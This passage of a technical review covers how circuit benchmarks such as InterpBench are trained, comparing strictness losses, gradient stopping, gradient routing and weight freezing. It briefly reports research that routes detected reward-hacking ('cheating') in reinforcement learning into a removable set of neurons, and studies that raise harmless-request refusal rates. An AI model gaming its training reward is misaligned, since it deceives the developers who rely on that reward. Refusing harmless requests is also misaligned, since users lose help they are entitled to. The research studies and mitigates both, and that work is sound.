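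The loss is the same for both outcomes, but the resulting networks differ. When only the reader changes, the ±3 stays in the residual stream and occupies a direction that the circuit may need. A narrow stream has few such directions. When the node itself writes less, the disturbance disappears at its source.

As evidence of the second outcome, Gupta reports that the penalty "drastically decreased" the magnitudes of some non-circuit nodes. Gupta gives no figures and doesn't say how often later nodes learned to ignore a node that still produced output.

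Which of the two happens depends partly on whether the code detaches activations from the source run. Detaching an activation means treating it as a constant in the backward pass, so that no gradient flows into whatever computed it. The released settings include an option called `detach_while_caching`, whose name suggests that the code does this when it saves those activations for a swap.

That matters because the strictness step limits which weights receive gradients. In the run on the base input, the network computes n's activation and then discards it, so no gradient reaches n through the discarded value. Gradients do reach the later nodes that read the new value, as well as earlier nodes, whose outputs bypass n in the residual stream. The weights of n itself can receive gradients only through the source run, where they produced the new value, or if some of them act after the point of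 the swap.

An attention head, for instance, gathers information from other positions, then multiplies it by its output weights to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. The swap can come before or after that multiplication.

| Point of the swap | Source activation detached | Source activation not detached |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output weights | Only the output weights of n receive a signal | All weights of n receive a signal |
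| After the output weights | No weight of n receives a signal | All weights of n receive a signal |

When the activation is detached and the swap comes after the output weights, the strictness step can't directly reduce how much a node writes. It can only make the other nodes less sensitive to the swap, mainly by training them to read less. If the swap comes before the output weights, the step can shrink those weights so that the node writes little. The table follows from the chain rule and doesn't yet explain how any particular model came about.

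The same reasoning applies to the IIT step. Detaching blocks the gradient through the source run, one of the step's two gradient paths, so an aligned node would have to learn its role largely from steps in which training swaps a different node or no node at all.

It is unclear from the public record which cell of the table applies. In *Add new models*, iarcuschin (co-author Iván Arcuschin) uploaded ten of the later models, and every settings file there has the option switched on. The settings for the IOI model also have it on. The evidence for the older models conflicts. The published table shows the option as on for the fraction task, but that model's settings file, *InterpBench / 3 /meta.json*, doesn't contain it, so the table entry may be a default value that filled a gap. None of these files specifies the point of the swap.

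Gupta observed that some nodes shrank. This would be consistent with activations being swapped before the output weights, or with gradients flowing through the source activations. It doesn't prove either, because the behaviour step also trains non-circuit nodes and can shrink a node's output if it interferes with the circuit.

### Nodes that back each other up

The original strictness step resamples one non-circuit node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that a network could exploit this. They imagined a model with three attention heads and one MLP block, in which one head and the MLP block form the circuit. The two spare heads learn the same task as the circuit's head. The MLP block compares the outputs of all three and discards any that differs from the other two. Since training never resamples both spare heads in the same step, one of them can always support the right answer.

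They speculated about this but did not demonstrate it in a trained model. But a small variation on h1 and h2 shows that it is possible in principle. Let the aligned node be a = x, with x either +1 or −1. Two later non-circuit nodes copy it, so n₁ = n₂ = a, and an MLP block in the circuit outputs the majority value of a, n₁ and n₂. The base input is +1 and the source input is −1.

| Resampled nodes | Votes of a, n₁, n₂ | Output | Target |
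|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| n₁ | +1, −1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| n₂ | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | +1 |
| n₁ and n₂ | +1, −1, −1 | **−1** | +1 |

Together, the copies can override the circuit on every input. Neither the IIT step nor a strictness step on a single copy detects this; only swapping the copies jointly does.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore changed the sampling so that every non-circuit node has an independent 50% chance of being resampled in each strictness step. All the chosen nodes take their activations from the same source input. With two spare heads, a quarter of the steps resample both, half resample exactly one, and a quarter resample neither and so are ordinary training steps. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the models they added after their main evaluation, to discourage backup behaviour.

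The example depends on the majority vote. If the output were a plain sum, resampling either copy would change it, and one-at-a-time sampling would be enough. Backup requires a later node that responds non-linearly to the others, as MLP blocks do.

Resampling every non-circuit node in every step would be no substitute for random subsets. Two nodes that always cancel, such as +x and −x, still cancel when both take their values from the same source. Random subsets separate such pairs half the time. If the output reads all non-circuit nodes linearly and the network is otherwise accurate, the expected penalty for contributions X₁, X₂, … under 50% sampling works out as

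½·Σ Var(Xᵢ) + ½·Var(Σ Xᵢ)

The first term penalizes each node for varying on its own, and the second penalizes the nodes for varying together. With contributions of ±1, the penalty is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 for the cancelling pair and ½·2 + ½·4 = 3 for two identical copies.

Random sampling doesn't test every combination equally well. Seven non-circuit nodes have 128 possible subsets, and each additional node doubles the number. If a backup scheme fails only when a particular set of five nodes are all disturbed together, random sampling would test it in one step out of 32. Gupta cites the exponential growth in the number of interventions as one reason the approach doesn't scale. The 50% rule needs only one extra intervention per step, but it rarely tests large backup groups.

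### One update instead of three

The original algorithm takes three separate steps per batch, each following the gradient of a different loss. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found this troubling, because the network moves towards a minimum of one loss, then of another, and then of the third. Adding the losses and taking one step would be more natural:

total loss = IIT loss + strictness loss + behaviour loss

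with each term already multiplied by its weight. But Gupta and colleagues had found that a single step worked worse, and Anders got the same result with Adam's default settings.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly old values fade from these averages. Their defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, give a memory of roughly ten steps for the gradients and a thousand for the squares. Anders reasoned that if alternating between losses helped, this memory might be the problem, since alternation gives the averages time to recover between two steps on the same loss. Lowering β₂ to 0.9 and leaving β₁ unchanged allowed the network to converge with the summed loss and one update per batch. This doesn't confirm the explanation, since a shorter memory also changes the optimiser's behaviour in other ways.

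Anders and Garriga-Alonso also lowered the weight of the behaviour loss from 1 to 0.4, leaving the IIT loss at 1 and the strictness loss at 0.4. They argued that the behaviour and strictness losses both reward the correct answer, but the behaviour loss favours using the whole network to get it, while the strictness loss favours getting it without the non-circuit nodes. They therefore gave the two equal weight, and kept the IIT weight above their sum because matching the high-level model is the hardest part of training. They also replaced the fixed learning rate with one that falls linearly from 0.001 to 0.0002.

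The earlier code computed IIA for one sampled node in each validation batch. The new version also tests every aligned node and averages the results, so a high score no longer depends on which node the code sampled.

### Accuracies of the later models

Gupta and colleagues added 69 models to *InterpBench* after their main evaluation. Ten implement more of the team's own circuits, and 59 come from TracrBench, a separate collection of Tracr programs. According to the paper, all 69 use the summed loss, the 50% sampling and Adam coefficients of 0.9 and 0.9. The team also reports trying other combinations of loss weights and up to 3,000 epochs.

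Sixty-five of the 69 models answer every validation input correctly without intervention, and the lowest accuracy is 99.964%. IIA is at least 99.9% for every model. SIIA is at least 99.9% for all but one model and exactly 100% for 12. The following selection includes the lowest value of each score.

| Case | Task | Accuracy (%) | IIA (%) | SIIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Count how often each token occurs | 100 | 99.919 | 99.623 |
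| 77 | Apply the tangent function to each element | 100 | 99.999 | 99.906 |
| 63 | Count the smaller elements for each element | 99.964 | 99.901 | 99.920 |
| 25 | Normalise token frequencies | 99.989 | 99.900 | 99.965 |
| 2 | Reverse the sequence | 100 | 99.978 | 99.996 |
| 124 | Check whether all elements are equal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Many scores lie just above 99.9%, perhaps because of early stopping. The ten files in *Add new models* set the early-stopping threshold at 99.9%, so training could end as soon as the scores passed it. An SIIA of 99.92% may therefore reflect when training stopped, and longer training might have raised it. The same files set the strictness weight to 0.7 for four models and 1 for six. Because the settings differ between tasks, the high scores don't show how reliably a single setting would work.

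The tasks also vary considerably in difficulty. Many of the TracrBench programs apply one function to each number separately, such as doubling it. The doubling model has 384 parameters, and its task doesn't require moving information between positions, so it is fairly easy to keep spare attention heads from affecting the output. Reversing a sequence requires attention, and the model that does it has four layers and 150,528 parameters. Its SIIA of 99.996% is better evidence that the penalty works on a circuit with several interacting parts.

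Case 7, which has the lowest SIIA, may not have been trained with the new procedure. The paper includes it among the models trained with the summed loss, but *benchmark_cases_metadata.csv* lists it with three separate updates per batch, a strictness weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01. Either it was retrained later, or the only model below 99.9% came from the older algorithm.

An SIIA of 99.623% means that about one swap in 265 changes the output. This is an average, so the rate may be higher for some nodes than for others. For example, if a network had seven non-circuit nodes, only one of them affected the output, and nodes were resampled one at a time, that node would change the output in 2.6% of its swaps. The paper doesn't specify whether the SIIA figures for the later models come from single or joint swaps, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 100% that Gupta and colleagues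 required of the 16 main models.

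## Stopping gradients outside the circuit

Gradient stopping is meant to keep non-circuit nodes from learning the task, whereas the strictness loss trains them until swapping their activations makes no difference. Gradient stopping only blocks gradients along some paths through the network, so it adds no loss term or extra forward passes.

### Where to cut

A node with a gradient stop works normally in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training software treats the node's output as a constant, so nothing used to compute that output receives a gradient through it.

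Let h be the stream as node n reads it, and let sg(z) stand for a value equal to z whose derivative is zero. The stream after the node is then:

- h + n(h) in ordinary training
- h + sg(n(h)) with a stop at the node's output
- h + n(sg(h)) with a stop at the node's input

A stop at the output blocks all gradients to the node's weights, so they stay at their random starting values throughout training, apart from any weight decay (which shrinks weights slightly at every step). If the stop is at the input instead, the node's weights still receive gradients and learn, but no gradient passes through the node to earlier ones. In both cases, gradients still flow past the node through the separate h term, so earlier parts of the circuit can train.

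If the gradient is stopped at a node's input, the node can still learn the task from whatever the residual stream already contains, so this does little to prevent leakage. Gupta lists stopping gradients outside the circuit among the alternatives to the strictness loss that the team considered, but doesn't specify where the stop was. Given the aim, it was more likely at the output.

| Method | Do the node's weights change? | Does a signal pass through it to earlier nodes? | Does its forward contribution shrink? |
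|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stop at the output | No | No | No, nothing trains it to |
| Gradient stop at the input | Yes | No | Only if one of the losses favours it |
| Weight freezing | No | Yes | Not through its own weights, though its inputs may drift |
| Strictness loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as it varies between inputs |

The last row describes strict interchange intervention training as a whole, because the strictness step alone can't always reach the node's weights.

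### A leak that training cannot remove

This example is invented, and its numbers come from algebra, not from training a network. The task is to output 3x, where the inputs x have mean zero and variance σ². The circuit is one node that computes a·x, where a is trainable. A node outside the circuit computes r·x, and stopping the gradient at its output keeps r at its random starting value of 0.7. The network outputs the sum of the two nodes.

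With squared error, the behaviour loss is

(a + r − 3)²·σ²

which is zero at a = 2.3. The network then answers every input correctly, but only because the circuit has compensated for the leak. It computes 2.3x and relies on the non-circuit node for the other 0.7x.

The IIT loss gives a different answer. Resampling the circuit's node produces a·x_s + r·x_b, where x_s is the source input and x_b the base input, and the target is 3·x_s. The two inputs are independent and average zero, so the cross term vanishes and the loss is

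((a − 3)² + r²)·σ²

This is lowest at a = 3. Even there it is 0.49σ², because the non-circuit node still contributes 0.7 times the base input.

When the two losses are weighted equally, a settles at 2.65, halfway between the values that minimise each one. The total loss is then (0.35² + 0.35² + 0.7²)·σ² = 0.735σ², and further training can't lower it. The network now outputs 3.35 when x is 1, so it gets the ordinary task wrong as well as the swaps.

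In this example the strictness loss has the same formula as the IIT loss. Resampling the non-circuit node gives a·x_b + r·x_s, and the target is 3·x_b.

| Losses in training | r | a | Behaviour loss | IIT loss | Strictness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Fixed at 0.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.98σ² | 0.98σ² |
| IIT only | Fixed at 0.7 | 3 | 0.49σ² | 0.49σ² | 0.49σ² |
| Behaviour and IIT | Fixed at 0.7 | 2.65 | 0.12σ² | 0.61σ² | 0.61σ² |
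| All three | Trainable, ends at 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the strictness loss while r stays fixed doesn't help much. It moves a to about 2.77 and leaves a total of 1.31σ². The penalty can't shrink the outside node's contribution because the stop blocks the gradient to that node's weights. The problem in this example comes entirely from fixing r. If r could train, the IIT loss alone would bring r to zero, because the two nodes run in parallel and the circuit's node carries everything the task needs.

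The example also assumes that the output adds the two nodes together. If the output instead multiplies the non-circuit node by its own trainable weight w, giving a·x + w·(0.7x), the IIT loss pushes w towards zero, every loss can reach zero, and the stop does no harm. A stop can therefore be enough when the rest of the network is able to ignore the node, but it doesn't make the network ignore it. With the behaviour loss alone and a and w both starting at zero, training ends at a ≈ 2.01 and w ≈ 1.41, so about a third of the output comes through the non-circuit node even though that node's own weights never changed.

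### When the non-circuit node comes later

If the non-circuit node reads the circuit's result instead of the input, it contributes r·(a·x) and the output is 1.7a·x. Both the behaviour loss and the IIT loss reach zero at a ≈ 1.76, even though the non-circuit node then supplies about 1.24x of the 3x output, or 41%. Resampling that node reveals its contribution, producing an expected squared error of 3.05σ².

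Here the stop also distorts the circuit's gradient. The backward pass treats r·(a·x) as a constant, so it omits the part of a's effect that runs through the later node. The true gradient is 1 + r = 1.7 times the one used in training, which only slows training down. If r were −2, the factor would be −1 and the gradient used in training would point the wrong way. The correct solution would then be a = −3, but training from a = 0 would increase a indefinitely. A random node should rarely reverse the circuit's effect like this, but milder distortions are likely wherever non-circuit nodes sit between the circuit and the output.

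### Gradient routing

Most of what researchers have measured about blocking gradients comes from work with another purpose. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the stop depend on the training example, in order to control which part of a network learns from which data. Their rule for the backward pass puts a factor α on every connection from a node v to a later node u, separately for each example i:

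routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u, i) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over all nodes u that read v directly. The α values don't change the forward pass, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training. Stopping gradients at the outputs of non-circuit nodes is the special case in which α is 0 on every connection leaving such a node, for every example.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and masked the gradients wherever the next token was "California". In layers 6 to 18, gradients from those positions could flow back through only one dimension of the residual stream. After training, adding a number to that dimension steered the model towards writing about California. The dimension was also closely aligned with tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been masked. They call this absorption: a region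 that has learned something from the masked examples also helps to predict related examples, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Another experiment compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 went to the first 16 numbers and gradients from 5 to 9 to the rest. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Cloud and colleagues also penalised the size of the 32 numbers to get the halves to specialise. That fits the 3x example, in which blocking a gradient doesn't shrink a node's existing output.

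Routing is mainly used to remove dangerous material, such as virology, from a model. Developers route the material into a chosen region during training and delete the region afterwards. Deletion makes the problem easier than it is for a circuit benchmark, because a deleted node's forward contribution during training matters only if the rest of the network has come to depend on it. The non-circuit nodes in *InterpBench* must stay in place with ordinary weights, since deleting them would bring back the empty components that made compiled models unrealistic. Routing also requires two kinds of data to separate, but in most *InterpBench* models every input belongs to one task. The model for indirect object identification, which also predicts ordinary text, would be a more natural candidate.

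A model can depend substantially on the region. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens into 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those dimensions raised the loss by 1.69 on text related to bioweapons and by 1.94 on general educational web text, so the model had relied on the region at least as much for general text as for the targeted text. They then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps, and retrained it on two of the bioweapons-related examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the bioweapons-related text and 0.03 above it on the web text, so the deletion had removed some of the targeted knowledge.

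### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) changed where the mask applies and what happens in the forward pass. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves 64 MLP hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for the material to be removed. On examples labelled as such material, it computes all gradients normally, then zeroes the gradients of all other parameters so that only the reserved ones update. Unlabelled examples update all parameters.

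In effect, the method freezes the masked nodes' weights for one batch, but unlike a gradient stop, it still lets the signal pass through those nodes to earlier ones. Shilov and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this. First, blocking the signal at an activation alters the gradients of all the remaining parameters, as it altered the gradient of a in the 3x example. Second, blocking it there still lets through some of the updates it is meant to stop. The original version of gradient routing masked activations inside the node, before the output weights. The gradient of an output weight is the activation before it times the signal after it, and a mask at that point removes neither, so the output weights kept learning from data they were not supposed to learn from.

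They compared the versions by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The original version finished training with roughly the same losses as a model trained without the biology articles had after 20% of its training. Selective gradient masking removed more biology at any given level of general performance, with a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

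The change to the forward pass may be the more relevant one for circuits. On some of the text that the model should keep, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero and train the rest to predict correctly without them. The reserved nodes act as non-circuit nodes for that text, and the step closely resembles a strictness loss that zero-ablates them all at once. Their results therefore come from masking gradients and ablating nodes together, and don't isolate the effect of masking.

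In reinforcement learning experiments, masking gradients was sometimes enough to keep the rest of a network independent of a region, but sometimes failed badly. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained language models with two added sets of neurons and routed detected cheating into one set, which they deleted afterwards. They ran some of the training steps with the removable set switched off. When they left those steps out, performance on the intended task after deletion fell to nearly zero in two of six toy environments and below that of the untrained model in another. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving them out made no significant difference.

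### Measured leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues also use the word leakage, but they mean knowledge that ends up outside the reserved parameters and survives their deletion. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish as well as their model did after deletion, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. A model with 64 million parameters, trained with 144 million unlabelled tokens, retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007. Simply discarding the labelled Spanish would give a leakage of 1 by definition, because every unlabelled token would train the whole network.

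For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the residual stream also widened from 128 to 512 dimensions, the number of layers doubled, and the training data grew about eightfold.

These low figures don't carry over to circuits. The test deletes the region that is supposed to hold the knowledge and measures what the remainder can do alone. The corresponding test of a circuit would disable the circuit and check whether the other nodes can perform the task. Strict interchange intervention accuracy comes from the opposite test, which leaves the circuit running and disturbs the other nodes. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other. In the 3x example with a = 2.3, the non-circuit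 node alone would give 0.7x, a poor answer, yet it shifts every output. The *InterpBench* models are also far smaller than 8 million parameters, many of them by a factor of more than 50, so even a trend in the right quantity would have to be extrapolated a long way.

The reason for the low leakage is also uncertain. If absorption explains it, unlabelled Spanish should mostly update the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that, relative to their size, those parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. But the other parameters received updates of similar strength from both languages, which is harder to reconcile with such low leakage. In exploratory experiments, Ward and colleagues didn't find a strong separation between their two sets of neurons.

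Later work has trained larger models without repeating this measurement. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with a removable module for each of several sensitive subjects. They measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half the data unlabelled, deleting modules left a score of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering the data. In their experiments with 800-million-parameter models, they let half the batches on sensitive subjects update the shared parameters too, because stricter isolation made the model worse at those subjects when the modules were switched on. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to individual Wikipedia articles.

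With full labels, the score on removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, fell as models grew. It fell in much the same way for models trained on filtered data, which have no module from which anything could leak, so the trend doesn't show that blocking gradients works better in larger networks. Roland and colleagues also note that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

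## Freezing the weights outside the circuit

Weight freezing lets the training signal pass through nodes outside the circuit and skips only the update to their weights. A frozen node still runs in every forward pass and computes the same function throughout training. However, its input comes from the residual stream, which changes as the trainable nodes before it are updated, so its output can change substantially even though its weights don't.

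### One training step through a frozen head

In this invented example, a frozen head outside the circuit sits between two trainable circuit nodes, A and B. Node A writes a = p·x to the stream, where x is the input. The head reads a and adds h = 0.5·a. Node B reads the sum and outputs y = q·(a + h). Training can change p and q but not the head's 0.5. Suppose x is 1, the correct output is 3, and p and q both start at 1.

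1. In the forward pass, a = 1 and h = 0.5, so B reads 1.5 and the output is 1.5. The squared error is 2.25.
2. In the backward pass, the gradient at the output is 2·(1.5 − 3) = −3. Multiplying it by what B read gives the gradient for q, −4.5. The gradient for p has two parts, −3 along the direct route from A to B and −3 × 0.5 = −1.5 through the head, which also add up to −4.5.
3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update raises p and q to 1.225. The head's weight has a gradient of −3, but training ignores it.
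4. In the next forward pass, a = 1.225 and h = 0.6125, and the output is about 2.25.

The head now contributes 22.5% more. A gradient stop at its output would have removed the −1.5 and left p with a gradient of −3. Freezing keeps the circuit's gradients correct, but it also lets A learn to write outputs that the head turns into something useful.

Training converges when 1.5·p·q = 3. The network then outputs 3x, with 2x coming directly from A and x through the frozen head. The IIT loss is also zero, because swapping a changes h too. Resampling the head alone gives 2·x_b + x_s instead of 3·x_b, so the expected squared error is twice the variance of x.

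### Random, zero and pretrained weights

Training can't change a frozen node's weights, so their starting values matter a lot. If they are random, the node adds an arbitrary function of its input to the residual stream, which disturbs any signal the circuit writes in the same direction. The function is also fixed, so its output carries information about the input that later trainable nodes can learn to use.

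Gupta and colleagues considered freezing for *InterpBench*, but Gupta writes, without giving figures, that it did not work as well as the strictness loss. Gupta tentatively suggests that because the models started from random weights, non-circuit nodes would always add noise where the signal was supposed to be, and that the very small residual streams may have made this worse.

Freezing a node's output weights and bias at zero removes the noise completely. The node then adds nothing on any input, so resample, mean and zero ablation all leave the network's behaviour unchanged. But the node might as well have been deleted, which would bring back the unrealistic idle components of compiled Tracr models. Freezing the output weights at small random values is a possible compromise, although later nodes can learn larger reading weights that amplify the node's output again.

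A node frozen at its pretrained values keeps doing what it did before, including anything that helped with the task. In GPT-2 small, for example, freezing the backup heads would not stop them from copying the name. Freezing nodes at pretrained values suits developers who want a model to keep its existing abilities while it learns something new, which is the aim of most research on freezing.

### When a frozen computation stays the same

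In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) states when this use of freezing protects a computation. A group of frozen units, called the core, gives the same outputs for the same external inputs throughout training if no path leads into it from any trainable parameter. Aguilar calls the core exposed if any such path remains, because updates elsewhere can then change its inputs.

The first experiment tested this condition in VGG-8, a small image classifier without a residual stream. The network had learned to recognise objects and then had to learn to read house-number digits. Aguilar froze 70% of its units and either cut the connections from trainable units into the core or left them in place. The table shows object-recognition accuracy after the digit training, averaged over 20 runs.

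| How the core was chosen | Incoming paths cut | Incoming paths kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removal-value, a score for how much a unit contributes to its layer | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| DEFT, an earlier method that introduced the cuts | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| At random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

All six versions reached 80% to 82% accuracy on the new task. Freezing alone preserved very little performance on the old task. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network left 6.0% in a related run with a somewhat different procedure. Cutting the paths made a large difference, but only for cores that contained units important to the old task.

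In a transformer, the residual stream keeps these paths open. Aguilar writes the input to hidden unit i of the MLP block in layer ℓ, at token position t, as

aᵢ(t) = s_t · ⟨wᵢ ⊙ g, h_t⟩, where h_t = e_t + Σ_{k<ℓ} (A_k(t) + M_k(t)) + A_ℓ(t)

Here wᵢ is the vector of the unit's own weights, g is the vector of normalisation weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. The angle brackets denote the dot product of the result with the stream h_t, which s_t rescales. The stream is the sum of the initial vector e_t and the outputs of earlier attention layers (A) and MLP blocks (M). Freezing the unit fixes only wᵢ in this formula.

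Aguilar also measured what changed the frozen units' inputs during fine-tuning of a language model. Attention accounted for about 49% of the total change and trainable MLP units for 27%. The remaining 24% came from the frozen units themselves, which passed on changes in their own inputs to frozen units in later layers. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss of old abilities by 57% or 68%, depending on the number format used in training.

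In the main language experiment, Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Aguilar measured the model's old abilities by its lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%.

| What training kept fixed | Lowest old-task score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7% |
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| All attention weights | 35.6% |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of MLP weights | 42.6% |
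| Attention and the 35.2% of MLP weights with the highest drift-value | 50.2% |

The model learned about 99% of the facts in every case. Drift-value estimates how much an update to a weight would disturb the rest of the network. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by δ changes output i by δ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. The score is therefore rᵢ²·E[xⱼ²], where rᵢ is how strongly the rest of the MLP block passes the change on. The empirical Fisher, an established gradient-based score, did about as well, at 51.1%.

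Cutting only some of the paths did not preserve the image accuracy of DINOv3, an image model, when it was trained to recognise three-dimensional point clouds. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 4.4% when Aguilar cut the MLP connections into a core chosen by DEFT, and to 3.0% when those connections were left in place. The residual paths stayed open in both cases. Open paths don't always cause damage, however, because freezing the entire original model and training only newly added units kept accuracy at 72.5%, even though the new units write to the same residual stream.

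Aguilar protects frozen units from trainable ones, whereas a circuit benchmark has to protect a trainable circuit from the frozen nodes around it. In VGG-8, Aguilar cuts the connections from trainable to frozen units but keeps those from frozen to trainable units, so that new computations can reuse old features. In a circuit benchmark, leakage would travel along the connections that this method keeps. Cutting those instead would let the non-circuit nodes write only to one another, which amounts to deleting them. The accuracy figures are therefore little evidence about leakage, but the measured changes in frozen units' inputs are directly relevant because they confirm that a node's contribution can change even when its weights are fixed.

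### Fine-tuning only the circuit

Researchers have also frozen all the weights outside a circuit to change one behaviour of a pretrained model. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this approach to make chat models refuse one category of harmful request without refusing harmless ones.

They first ran an attribution method, EAP-IG, which estimates how much each component affects the choice between refusing and complying. They scored only the output channels of MLP blocks and selected the top 15% or 20%, which contain less than 5% of the model's parameters. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, one with refusals as the answers and the other with compliant replies. In both copies, they set the gradients of all other weights to zero just before each update. This is weight freezing from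 pretrained values. The final model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α·(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the refusing and complying copies, and α sets the strength of the change.

Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% to 64.6% before editing. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from at most 1.4% to at most 15.8%. General knowledge hardly changed in the two models tested most fully, but exact instruction-following fell by up to 8.5 percentage points. All results come from a single random seed.

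Kasliwal and colleagues tested whether selecting a circuit helped by comparing their method with one that could edit all MLP output weights. For crime-related requests to Llama-3.1-8B, both methods refused about 85% of harmful requests, but the circuit method refused 2.6% of harmless ones, compared with 15.4% for the other method. For sexual content, the circuit method refused more harmless requests (7.2% compared with 3.8%), at nearly equal refusal of harmful ones. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the circuit method's advantage to the selection alone, but the comparison method also used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and ran for 25 epochs instead of 8.

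In a second, cleaner control, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same settings but selected the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked | Gemma-3-4B: before | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 34.8 | 79.8 | 90.8 |
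| Hate | 61.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Health | 12.2 | 19.0 | 51.4 | 4.6 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 1.0 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
| Sexual | 8.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 8.0 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

On Llama, the highest-ranked channels worked better in every category, by about 20 points on average, so the ranking is informative. But the paper's statement that the lowest-ranked channels have a non-trivial effect only for crime and hate doesn't fit its own results. On Gemma, editing the lowest-ranked channels achieved most of the increase in four categories and exceeded it for health, though the health edit also made the model refuse 26.4% of harmless requests.

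### Why a confined update doesn't confine the behaviour

Freezing the weights outside the circuit stops training from changing them, but the frozen nodes still take part in the forward pass. In the example with A and B, training updated only the circuit, yet a third of the answer came through the frozen head.

The refusal circuits must depend on frozen nodes too. Whether a model should refuse depends on words earlier in the request, and only attention heads can carry that information to the position where the answer begins, but the editable weights all belong to MLP blocks. The edited weights may send a stronger signal, but frozen heads must still help detect the harmful request or pass the signal on. Kasliwal and colleagues note that redundant pathways may remain. To test whether refusal is confined to the circuit, researchers would have to resample the other nodes in the edited model and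 check that it still refuses the same requests.

The success of the lowest-ranked channels suggests a second difficulty. Training can often produce the same behaviour by changing different parts of the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, identified 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B as the circuit for a task, froze the rest, and fine-tuned the model while also training it to keep its performance on another task. Choosing 800 matrices at random worked about as well for arithmetic, and both versions did better than training the whole model. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

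They argue that circuits move during fine-tuning, so the initial circuit leaves out components that the trained model would have used. In support of this, they got better results when they first fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then trained only those components, starting from the original weights. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) also reports that circuits located beforehand don't predict how the mechanism shifts. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that circuit-guided training improved LoRA's accuracy on five mathematical tasks. Its method used information about how circuits change during fine-tuning, so this result is compatible with the earlier ones.

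Chen and colleagues expected initial circuits to be more useful for factual knowledge, because MLP components moved less than attention components in their experiments. When they trained a model to forget biological knowledge, its error rate on that material was 73.6% with the circuit-based freeze, 71.6% with a random freeze and 68.5% with no freezing. The circuit's advantage over random selection was small but in the expected direction. Freezing also did not keep the circuit stable. By their measure, the components' causal effects shifted more with the circuit-based freeze than with no freezing, at 1.05 against 0.84 for attention components and 0.74 against 0.57 for MLP components. The measure combines trainable and frozen components, so it doesn't show how much the frozen ones contributed.

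The components that carry a behaviour can also differ from those that are best to train. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found in 2023 that causal tracing, a patching method for locating information in a model, did not predict where an edit would succeed. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) tested whether the same is true of fine-tuning. Asiaee copied activations from a fine-tuned version of Pythia-410M, a small language model, into the original as it processed the same input. Copying the activations of five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement on a general knowledge test, measured by the probability of the reference answer.

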